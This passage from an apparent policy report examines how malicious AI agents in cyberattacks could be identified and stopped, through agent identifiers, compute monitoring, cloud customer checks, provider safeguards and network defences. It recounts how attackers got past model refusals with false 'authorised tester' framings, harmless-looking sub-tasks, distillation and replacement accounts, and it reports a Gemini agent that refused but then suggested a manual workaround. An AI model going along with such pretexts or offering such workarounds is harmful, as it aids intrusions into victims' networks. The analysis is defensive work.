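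Limiting the requirement to high-stakes services would reduce these costs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest starting with large financial transactions and with services that let agents contact people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where regulators already have the power to set such rules. They want governments to consider making identifiers compulsory in these sectors, and to help poorer organisations with grants or tax credits.

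### What exists at the end of 2026

**Some companies already sign their bots' web traffic.** Under Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes a public key at a web address. Its agent signs each request and includes that address. The website then fetches the key and checks the signature. The security vendor CHEQ reports that OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, that Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its agents' requests, and that Google began signing its crawlers' traffic in June. Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can check the signatures, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

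These signatures prove much less than the hospital's token does. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at the stated address. It does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The main benefit of a signature is to stop impostors from posing as a well-known company's agent.

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, is still developing the standard behind the scheme. The IETF announcement gave April 2026 as the target for submitting a specification for approval, but the specification was still a working draft on 1 September. At a meeting in November 2025, several participants asked what problem the documents were meant to solve, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. The July 2026 agenda allotted 40 minutes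 each to signed identities and anonymous credentials, so the group was still considering both. A separate proposal would add a "Signature Agent Card" (IETF, 2026) on which operators state who they are, what their agent is for and how many requests to expect.

**Companies can also buy identity systems for their own agents.** Microsoft's Entra can issue agent identifiers, flag unusual behaviour and let an administrator mark an agent as compromised. Okta sells a rival system. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that authentication is much weaker between organisations than within one, and that the competing formats do not fully work together. An outside attacker's agent would not be registered in any of these systems.

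**Government work is still at the consultation stage.** In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues). In it, NIST asks how organisations should identify and control agents that can enter their systems and act with little supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In November, the NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, about what the project should cover and whether it should build a demonstration. Compulsory identifiers for critical infrastructure remain a proposal.

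Nobody appears to have published data on whether any of these schemes reduces abuse. The available reports cover which companies sign requests and which can check them, but not how many attacks the checks have stopped. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend testing the value of identifiers in critical infrastructure. A bank could compare how many malicious sessions its analysts find per thousand examined before and after it requires identifiers at its interface for agents. It would also have to monitor its ordinary website, because the rule would look like a success if attackers had merely moved there.

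## Can monitoring computing power find them?

An agent without an identifier still has to run on a chip somewhere. Governments and companies can monitor computing power in four ways:

- **Chip sales and locations.** Governments can require a licence to export advanced AI chips and ask where they will end up.
- **Cloud customers.** Companies that rent out chips can check who their customers are.
- **Large training runs.** Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, which is hard to hide from the chips' owner.
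- **Patterns of use in a data centre.** Power consumption and network traffic show roughly what kind of work the chips are doing.

All four work best against someone training a leading model. A person who downloads a finished model and runs it as an agent needs far less computing power.

### What a cloud company sees without reading a customer's work

Cloud companies rent out computers on which customers run their own software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used interviews and privacy policies to establish what these companies record.

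| Information | Examples | Does the company have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, address, card number, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the work slows down |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some companies do | Partly, but the work slows down |
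| The work itself | Code, data | No, by design | – |

Even without the information in the table's last row, a company can estimate how much computing a customer does and what kind. Training a leading model keeps tens of thousands of chips busy almost constantly. The chips exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one set of experiments cited by Heim and colleagues, software using such measurements told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of the workloads themselves, on few types of hardware, so accuracy would probably be lower in a commercial data centre.

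The same measurements might show that a customer is running a finished model, but not what the customer is using it for. An agent that answers customers' complaints and one that breaks into companies can put the same load on a chip, because the difference is in the text they process. Heim and colleagues conclude that a cloud company cannot currently recognise a particular model, or one behaving like a computer worm, without looking at the customer's code or data. The company can easily close a malicious agent's account, but it needs other information to identify that account.

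Traffic between the rented machine and the internet might reveal an attack in progress. An operator can avoid this by running the scaffold on a different machine, so that the rented one only receives and returns text.

### Know-your-customer checks for cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar checks for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. A customer would supply its registration papers, the names of its directors and ultimate owners, and the purpose of the work. The cloud company would check these against sanctions lists and report high-risk cases, such as a customer with unclear funding, to the government.

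The checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at the computing power used to train GPT-4. That training cost an estimated $50 million, so few customers would come near the threshold. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, and they could use their billing records to issue warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

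Heim and colleagues later proposed that cloud companies also check whether customers are doing the work they declared, and refuse chips to developers that have not met a legal requirement.

Banking also shows how such rules fail. After American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller deposits. Many banks ignored the rule for over a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim expected some AI developers to split their work between cloud companies in the same way.

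Egan and Heim designed their scheme to cover training models but not running them. They acknowledged that it would miss weaker models that could already help hackers. They also thought it would be harder for an AI system to rent computers for itself if companies accepted only real legal entities as customers. This would hinder an agent with no human operator, but a malicious operator could open the account on the agent's behalf.

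### The rules in force in late 2026

The United States has considered broad identity checks since 2021, when the White House's *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, to stop hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations). The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to carry out both orders. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that March AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished.

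A second attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It would not have restricted the open-weight models that malicious builders can download. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

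Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how American officials have instead attached customer checks to individual export licences. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China must certify that the buyer will screen remote users. The seller must also list the remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and North Korea.

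These rules left a gap because American export controls did not cover renting chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the gap to official opinions from 2009 and 2014. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* gives the example of a Chinese firm that rented 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips through a data centre in Indonesia. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the controls to remote access.

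The Commerce Department then issued its own rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will rent "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

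Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed, with linked data centres counted together. The January rule puts H200-class chips below 21,000 units each, so it would take more than 570 of them to reach the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists cyber-espionage among its reasons for the rule, but whether the rule applies depends on where a customer has its headquarters. A criminal gang based outside the countries it covers could rent thousands of chips without triggering it.

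The Washington Times (2026) reported that a US executive order signed that June gives the government early access to AI models, selected by their advanced hacking ability. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". It places the resulting duties on the model's developer and does not require cloud companies to identify their customers. Heim and colleagues also mention an EU rule that requires data centres of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy use and total data traffic. These reports can reveal a large site, but not what any one customer does there.

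### Why training thresholds miss an agent

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, and training takes about six. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs about 54 billion operations per token to run. An agent that processed a billion tokens would use 5.4 × 10^19 operations, and 10^26 is nearly two million times that number.

Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. The table uses the same speed per chip to convert other jobs into chip time. These conversions are based on the assumptions that the 27-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and that each step uses every parameter of the larger model.

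| Job | Operations | Chip-days | Fraction of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent processes a billion tokens (27 billion parameters) | 5.4 × 10^19 | 3 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Fine-tuning that model on a billion tokens | 1.6 × 10^20 | 9 | 1 in 620,000 |
| Fine-tuning a model with 1.1 trillion parameters on a billion tokens | 6.6 × 10^21 | 360 | 1 in 15,000 |
| A thousand agents process a billion tokens each (27 billion parameters) | 5.4 × 10^22 | 2,900 | 1 in 1,900 |
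| Training the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch | 2.4 × 10^24 | 130,000 | 1 in 41 |

The figures for agents are rough. Long inputs take extra computation, and chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than during training. Correcting for both might multiply the totals several times, but it could not close a nearly two-million-fold gap.

A billion tokens is enough for ten full-length attacks on AISI's simulated networks. An operator could run about 18 million such attacks with this model before reaching 10^26 operations.

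On these assumptions, even training the model from scratch takes less computing power than both the American and the European figures. In any case, a malicious builder can download the finished model, which runs on a single data-centre GPU.

### Rented, owned and stolen hardware

| Hardware | Who might notice | What they could see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from a cloud company | The company | Customer details, payments, chips, hours, traffic | Question the customer or close the account |
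| Owned by the operator | The seller, at the time of sale | Who bought the chip | Nothing once the chip has gone |
| Stolen | The rightful owner | Unexplained load or a higher bill | Shut the agent out |

Renting out computing power leaves the best records and lets the cloud company keep control. Writing about exports, Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company can cut off access at any time, while a government cannot take back a chip after it is sold.

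A small project that owns its hardware can avoid nearly all monitoring. A 27-billion-parameter model may fit on a high-end consumer graphics card, so a register of every chip that could run an agent would have to include those in gaming computers. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that even the AI Diffusion Rule covered a vast range of mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of their use.

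When attackers use stolen hardware, as in LLMjacking, identity checks lead to the victim rather than the attacker. The victim is better placed to notice the theft, but many owners of exposed servers evidently do not check for it.

Many malicious projects do not rent AI chips, because they use a model that a provider hosts, as most ARTEX users do. The cloud company that supplies the provider's chips sees only one large customer, the provider, which handles the attacker's requests on the same chips as everyone else's.

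The 2024 proposal would reach some of these users, because it covers every foreign customer of an American cloud company, including those who rent ordinary servers. Heim and colleagues report that critics say such broad checks would do little against hackers. This is plausible, since hackers can give false details or use a server in another country, but the checks would make careless operators easier to trace.

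### Signals that could still help

A thousand agents with a GPU each would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day at the $1 to $2 an hour that Palisade's researchers quoted. A new customer spending that much would stand out, but the operator could divide the agents among 50 accounts with only 20 GPUs each, spread across several companies. Agents that attack different targets barely need to communicate, so they are much easier to split up than a training run, whose chips must constantly exchange data.

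To detect this, cloud companies would have to compare customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that finds names that appear on two companies' lists without revealing the others. They note that competition law may restrict sharing this information. The method would still miss a customer who used a different false name at each company.

Fine-tuning a very large open-weight model to remove its refusals may take many chips for a short time. Retraining all the parameters usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 1.1 trillion parameters would therefore need nearly 18 terabytes, enough to fill about 125 H200 chips. A cloud company could see the burst of training, but many honest businesses adapt models in the same way. Methods that change only a small part of a model need fewer chips and would be even harder to notice.

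**Sudden growth in an account's use** is most useful for detecting stolen accounts. If a small firm's use jumps from one GPU to 100 overnight, the cloud company can ask the firm whether it ordered them, and the rightful owner will say no. But an attacker who opened the account can claim to be launching a product, and the cloud company has little way to check.

**Payment trails** help mainly after an attack. The 2021 order asked cloud companies to record how each foreign customer pays and the source of the payment, including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets. If two attacks came from accounts paid for with the same wallet, investigators could connect them. Stolen cards weaken the trail. Resellers do too, although the order also covered people who rent through someone else.

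A self-replicating agent, so far seen only in tests, could leave a different trace. Each copy has to transfer a very large model file and then keep a GPU busy. A cloud company that saw this pattern on many customers' machines within a few days might recognise the spread before any one victim did.

### Objections get stronger as the threshold falls

Critics object that compute monitoring would invade privacy, cost too much, push customers abroad and raise false alarms. Supporters have reasonable answers when the monitoring is of training runs, but most of those answers depend on monitoring very few customers.

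On privacy, Egan and Heim reply that billing records are enough to find large users, so nobody has to read a customer's data. But a threshold low enough to catch one agent would be around three chip-days. At that level, cloud companies would have to identify students and hobbyists, and still would not know what any of them was doing.

American institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules on financial crime. Egan and Heim expect a far smaller burden from their scheme because it would affect only a few rich companies. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *The Long Arm of US AI Regulation Reaches Through the Cloud*, the Commerce Department defended its broader proposal by saying that many cloud companies already collect the information it wanted. But investigating whether a customer's name is real costs much more than collecting it.

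Customers might also move to countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim answer that American companies own most of the world's large data centres and that governments could agree on common standards, as they have for banking. Their answer is more convincing for a customer who needs 60,000 linked chips than for one who needs a single GPU and can rent it almost anywhere. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that strict chip controls may also encourage a rival supply chain and more open-source development led by China. That would give attackers more models to choose from.

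Suppose 10 of a cloud company's 100,000 GPU customers run malicious agents, and an automatic test classifies 95% of customers correctly. The test would flag nine or ten of the malicious customers along with about 5,000 honest ones. If the company instead tested only the 40 customers with enough chips to train a leading model, it would expect about two false alarms and could investigate both. An accuracy of 95% is generous for this task, because the real experiments distinguished types of AI work and did not try to detect malice.

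### The scale at which monitoring becomes useful

Monitoring has little chance of finding a project that uses up to a few dozen GPUs. Check Point puts the cost of a large ARTEX attack at a few hundred dollars, which would rent one GPU for a week or two. Thousands of honest customers spend that much. For projects this small, identity and payment records can help police after a victim reports an attack, but they will rarely reveal one beforehand.

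Monitoring is more likely to find malicious agents when one customer controls several hundred GPUs. At Palisade's prices, 570 GPUs would cost roughly $14,000 to $27,000 a day, enough to justify a cloud company asking who the customer is and where the money comes from. A large extortion business or a state's front company might fail such a check. The number of chips is a better guide than the number of agents, because one GPU can serve several agents while others wait for their commands to finish. A group could still avoid attention by spreading its chips across many companies.

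Monitoring computing power works best against someone who tries to train a new leading model for malicious purposes. A cloud company would almost certainly notice tens of thousands of linked chips running for months. But a government could train the model in its own data centres, where no outside company would see it. Other countries would then have to rely on controlling chip sales. No malicious project documented so far is known to have trained a model on anything near that scale.

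## What can AI providers detect and stop?

When a malicious agent uses a hosted model, the provider can read the agent's instructions and the results of its commands, which a company that only rents out chips can't do.

Providers have five main defences. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers automatically, look for patterns across many sessions, close accounts, and pass what they learn to other companies.

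### Refusals and classifiers

TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* gives some idea of what refusals achieve. It draws on about 200 session logs, covering a month in March and April 2026, in which a Russian-speaking criminal used Google's Gemini coding agent to control eight computers in a dental clinic. His standing instructions told the agent that it was an authorised security tester, and it did most of what he asked. But it refused, even for a test, to create a program that would spread across a network by itself and infect as many machines as possible. He gave up on the idea and turned to other tasks. At other times the agent refused but then suggested how he could get round the obstacle by hand.

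The refusals blocked the most dangerous item on his list, but the rest of his business kept running. Whether a model refuses also depends on how the user words the request. Anthropic reports that Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants for a Russian propaganda operation, so the operator switched to a version based on anonymous sources. GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude, got past the model's training by giving it small jobs that looked harmless on their own.

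A classifier is a second model that scores requests and answers for signs of misuse. It takes no part in the conversation, so a cover story that gets past the main model may not get past the classifier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft, as they arrive. The company also uses probes, small detectors that check the model's internal calculations for signs of misuse.

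Some of the best public evidence that such safeguards work comes from Zhipu, the well-funded Chinese company behind the GLM models. Before it released GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to improve their own model's hacking skills by training it on Claude Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and that Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

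Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable or the restricted Mythos models. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the public couldn't use Fable until June, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Patterns, bans and warnings

Providers can detect some misuse only by looking across many requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check code for exploiting them. Any security analyst might send one of those prompts, but thousands in the same form look more like somebody building a stock of attack tools.

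Outsiders sometimes notice malicious use before the provider does. Anthropic found the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

Once a provider is sure an account is being misused, it can close it, but new accounts are easy to get. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a Chinese-linked group that tried to use a free program that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Alibaba was not breaking into anyone's network, but someone running a malicious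 agent needs far fewer accounts and could get them from similar suppliers.

Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against those accounts as a group. It can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve. This should make each replacement account more expensive, but criminals can get around identity checks. The same report describes some who tricked people into completing genuine checks for online services and then took over the verified sessions.

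A banned operator can also go to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that threat actors increasingly used several models. One was a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that a Chinese influence operator also used several models.

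Providers respond by sharing what they find. When Anthropic investigated a network of fake dating apps, it told the other AI companies whose models had done part of the work. A warning is most useful if it describes something the attacker cannot easily change. TrendAI points out that an agent can replace file names and other technical traces on demand, so defenders should look for patterns of behaviour.

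### Which banned accounts were most dangerous?

In a June 2026 Anthropic study, Guru and colleagues tested several signs that investigators use to judge an attacker. They selected 832 accounts with detailed enough records from those the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attack tactics, such as entering a network or stealing data, and the techniques for achieving them. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

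They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. A traditional formula would multiply these factors, so working malware with no known victim could score zero. Adding them avoids this, but the score then measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

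The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, so it explains about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 and received the maximum score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more. Technical skill was almost as weak a guide, with a correlation of 0.28.

What people did after entering a network was more informative. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one hacked machine to others. They averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Developing tools, mostly malware, was too common to distinguish one account from another, because 69% of accounts used Claude for it.

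The study compares possible warning signs with Anthropic's own risk scores, and nobody measured the damage each account did. Hands-on work in a victim's network presumably raises the impact rating, so part of the link between lateral movement and risk would come from the scoring itself. The study also covers only accounts that Anthropic had already caught. The range of techniques an account uses might still help to separate attackers from ordinary customers, but testing that would require data on both.

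The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase.

Anthropic attributes GTG-1002's danger to its scaffold, which chained ordinary techniques together and ran them with little human input. MITRE ATT&CK has no entries for this kind of automation, so Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE and developing ways to detect long automated sequences. Agents doing legitimate work also produce such sequences. About 80% of the banned accounts used Claude Code, as do many ordinary programmers.

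### Eleven false alarms for every real one

As with a test of cloud customers, most of a provider's alerts are false because malicious accounts are so rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would produce 900 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts would be real. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about 11 honest customers for each attacker and still miss 100 attackers.

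Reviewing accounts in stages deals with this by putting cheap tests first and expensive ones last. The table continues the example with assumed figures. An automatic review of each flagged account's whole history keeps 90% of the malicious accounts flagged and clears 95% of the honest ones. Human investigators then keep 95% of the remaining malicious accounts flagged and clear 98% of the remaining honest ones.

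| Stage | Malicious accounts left | Honest accounts left | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Detector | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Review of account history | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| Human investigators | 770 | 10 | 99% |

Investigators who spend half an hour on each account would need about 5,450 hours for the detector's full list and 655 hours for the shortened one. But every stage misses some attackers, and together the stages miss 230 of the original 1,000.

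The provider can also match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Blocking a single request may delay an honest customer by a minute, so an automatic system can do it on fairly weak evidence. The provider can wait to ban an account until someone has looked at it.

The example assumes that the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. If most false alarms came instead from honest people whose whole history looks suspicious, such as security researchers, the second stage might clear only half of them. About 5,000 honest accounts would then reach the investigators, and only 14% of the investigators' cases would be real.

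### Why security research looks like an attack

A security tester hired to attack a company's systems may ask a model for the same help an intruder would want. The provider usually cannot check whether the company gave permission.

Attackers exploit this by claiming to be researchers. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes attackers who pose as students in capture-the-flag competitions, where people practise hacking on purpose-built targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes other attackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. Some attackers use the same cover with their victims. In its December notice, the FBI warned that attack traffic may carry labels such as "authorized" or "security-scan".

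Some people do both legitimate security work and malicious hacking. Anthropic reports that one extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. In a Chinese espionage case, two of the operators were undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another.

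### Verified access for security professionals

Anthropic restricts higher-risk cybersecurity work that both attackers and defenders do, but its Cyber Verification Program lets defenders continue with it.

Verification could also reduce false alarms. Suppose 8,000 of the 9,999 honest accounts in the example belong to security professionals, and 80% of them get verified. If those 6,400 accounts no longer triggered alerts, the 900 malicious accounts would make up 20% of alerts instead of 8%.

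These checks take up honest users' time and reduce their privacy. A tester at a large security firm can easily show what the job involves, but a student or an independent researcher may struggle to. Looser checks would help them but also let in more attackers. Even a strict check establishes only who someone is and where they work, and the former intern in the Chinese case might have passed one.

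Verified accounts are also targets for theft. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with the stated goal of obtaining an unreleased Claude model, but did not get one. Providers therefore have reason to keep monitoring verified users and to give their most capable models to fewer people, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing.

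### Where providers lose sight of attackers

Each provider sees only the work that reaches its own servers. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese AI companies that spread their requests across several providers and switch automatically when one route is blocked. An attacker can split up a job in the same way, and then perhaps no single provider will see enough to recognise the attack. This is easier with frameworks such as ARTEX, which according to Greig can use any large language model.

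LLMjacking makes an attacker's requests look like a legitimate customer's. In the spring of 2026, a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker attacked European parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic reports that the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, with the hacker's requests mixed into the rightful owners' traffic. The hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, extortionists used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account and then tried to get more GPUs for them.

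Illicit resellers make it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. These services, known in China as "transfer stations", buy or steal access to American models and sell it to customers the provider would not accept. One account may therefore carry requests from many customers, and the provider can close it without ever learning which of them was planning an attack. The customers take risks too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" that was really another model, and stole its customers' genuine Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

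Even established companies have secretly passed customers' requests to other companies' models. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude, an American model, in ten days without telling the customers who sent them.

If an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, no provider sees the requests. But some developers of open-weight models also sell access to models on their own servers. One is DeepSeek, whose Flash models the FBI found most often on attackers' ARTEX systems. Where ARTEX connects to DeepSeek's service, the company could see the requests and close the account.

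### Do the controls prevent harm or move it?

Provider controls move some activity elsewhere, as when Zhipu changed models and Alibaba changed accounts. But the criminal in TrendAI's logs dropped the self-spreading program after the refusal, and TrendAI does not describe him taking the request to another model. Controls probably stop a larger share of the people who act on impulse or lack skill than of those with a budget and a plan.

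Controls that push attackers to another model can still reduce harm if that model is less effective for attacks. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a leading closed model and 2% succeed, causing 20 serious intrusions. Better controls then make 100 attackers give up and push 700 to an open-weight model, where 1% succeed. The other 200 go undetected and keep using the closed model. Serious intrusions fall from 20 to 11, although only a tenth of the attackers have stopped.

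This benefit lasts only while open-weight models are behind, currently by about four to seven months at hacking. Their low price could also reduce the benefit by letting attackers make more attempts. If each of the 700 attackers made twice as many, the total would return to 18, and the only remaining gain would come from the 100 who gave up.

Attackers who switch to downloaded models also become harder to study. Most of what the public knows about GTG-1002's methods comes from Anthropic's records. If the group had run a downloaded model, investigators would have had to rely on traces in the victims' networks.

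In one such investigation, Google's researchers found a criminal group's code for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They concluded that the group had probably developed the code with AI, though not with Gemini. Google worked with the software's maker to deal with the flaw, and may have prevented a mass attack. Controls on Gemini could not have done this, because the attackers weren't using it.

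### What open-weight developers can do before release

An open-weight developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to act before release. It can test the model for dangerous skills, offer it only on its own servers at first, or remove harmful material from the training data.

Removing attack material may still leave a new model much better at hacking than the one it replaces. If a developer's current model scores 30% on a hacking test and its next one would score 90% without the removal, cutting the new score to 80% cancels only a sixth of the improvement.

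The lower score could matter more in a long attack, because the failure rate in this example doubles from 10% to 20%. If an attack needs ten steps, each as hard as a typical task in the test, the chance of completing all ten without retries falls from 35% to 11%. But agents can usually retry, and with one retry at each step, the chance falls only from 90% to 66%.

Removing hacking material from a model's training data is likely to have a limited effect because hacking relies heavily on general skills. A model that can write programs, find errors and plan can work out much of an attack without having read about one. Anthropic's research on distillation supports this, finding that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous hacking abilities even when few of the answers concern hacking.

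Someone who downloads the model could also train it on the missing material. This is harder than training away refusals, because it takes good data as well as chips, but a state or a rich criminal group could obtain both. If anyone published the retrained model, everyone else could use it without repeating the work.

Filtering also hurts defenders, who need a model that understands attacks. A developer could publish the filtered version and keep a fuller one on its own servers for verified professionals. Those professionals would then have to send the developer details of their clients' weaknesses, and some of them choose open-weight models partly to avoid doing that.

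## What can targets, governments and police do?

An attacker who runs a downloaded, retrained or stolen model still has to get into somebody's network. The network's owner can make this harder without help from the agent's builder or the model's supplier.

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The post mostly recommends ordinary good practice, which would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) six days later, and Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, notes similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. CISA recommends no new kind of defence, because the frameworks use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more targets.

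### Which practices matter against a tireless attacker

According to Martin, the NCSC says agents search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. Skilled human attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else mostly faced crude automated scans. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that agents remove this limit because they can search any organisation's custom applications, forgotten web addresses and old code, so being obscure no longer protects anyone (summarised in Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*).

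An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina needed very little human direction. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, according to Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how an application handled database queries.

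Some familiar measures become much more valuable against a malicious AI agent. Suppose each system an organisation exposes to the internet has a 1% chance of containing a weakness the attacker can use. A human attacker has time to try only ten of these systems, while an agent tries them all.

| Systems exposed | Chance that the person gets in | Chance that the agent gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 87% |
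| 40 | 10% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |

Taking 160 of the 200 systems off the internet cuts the agent's chance of success by more than half, but it makes no difference to the person, who still has ten to try. Roth calls for "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to what people need for their jobs. This is tedious because someone has to find out which old systems are still in use, and closing the wrong one interrupts somebody's work.

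A software update doesn't cancel leaked passwords and keys. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets that applications use to sign in to cloud services. Their agents then used these secrets to act inside the affected organisations. The owner of a leaked secret has to replace it so that the old one stops working, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of the code even after the secret is deleted from the current one.

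CISA's other measures limit what an intruder can do with a stolen password or a single captured machine. Phishing-resistant login requires something that a fake website can't collect, such as a physical security key. Under least privilege, each account can access only what it needs. Segmentation puts barriers between parts of a network, so an intruder in one part has to break in again to reach another.

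### Detection turns retries into a risk

Barriers alone only delay an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier succeeds with probability *s*. Defenders notice each failed attempt with probability *d*, and then throw the attacker out. The attacker's chance of eventually getting past is:

*s* / (*s* + *d* − *sd*)

The table uses a success rate of 10% per attempt.

| Chance of noticing each failure | Gets past one barrier | Gets past two | Gets past five |
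|---|---|---|---|
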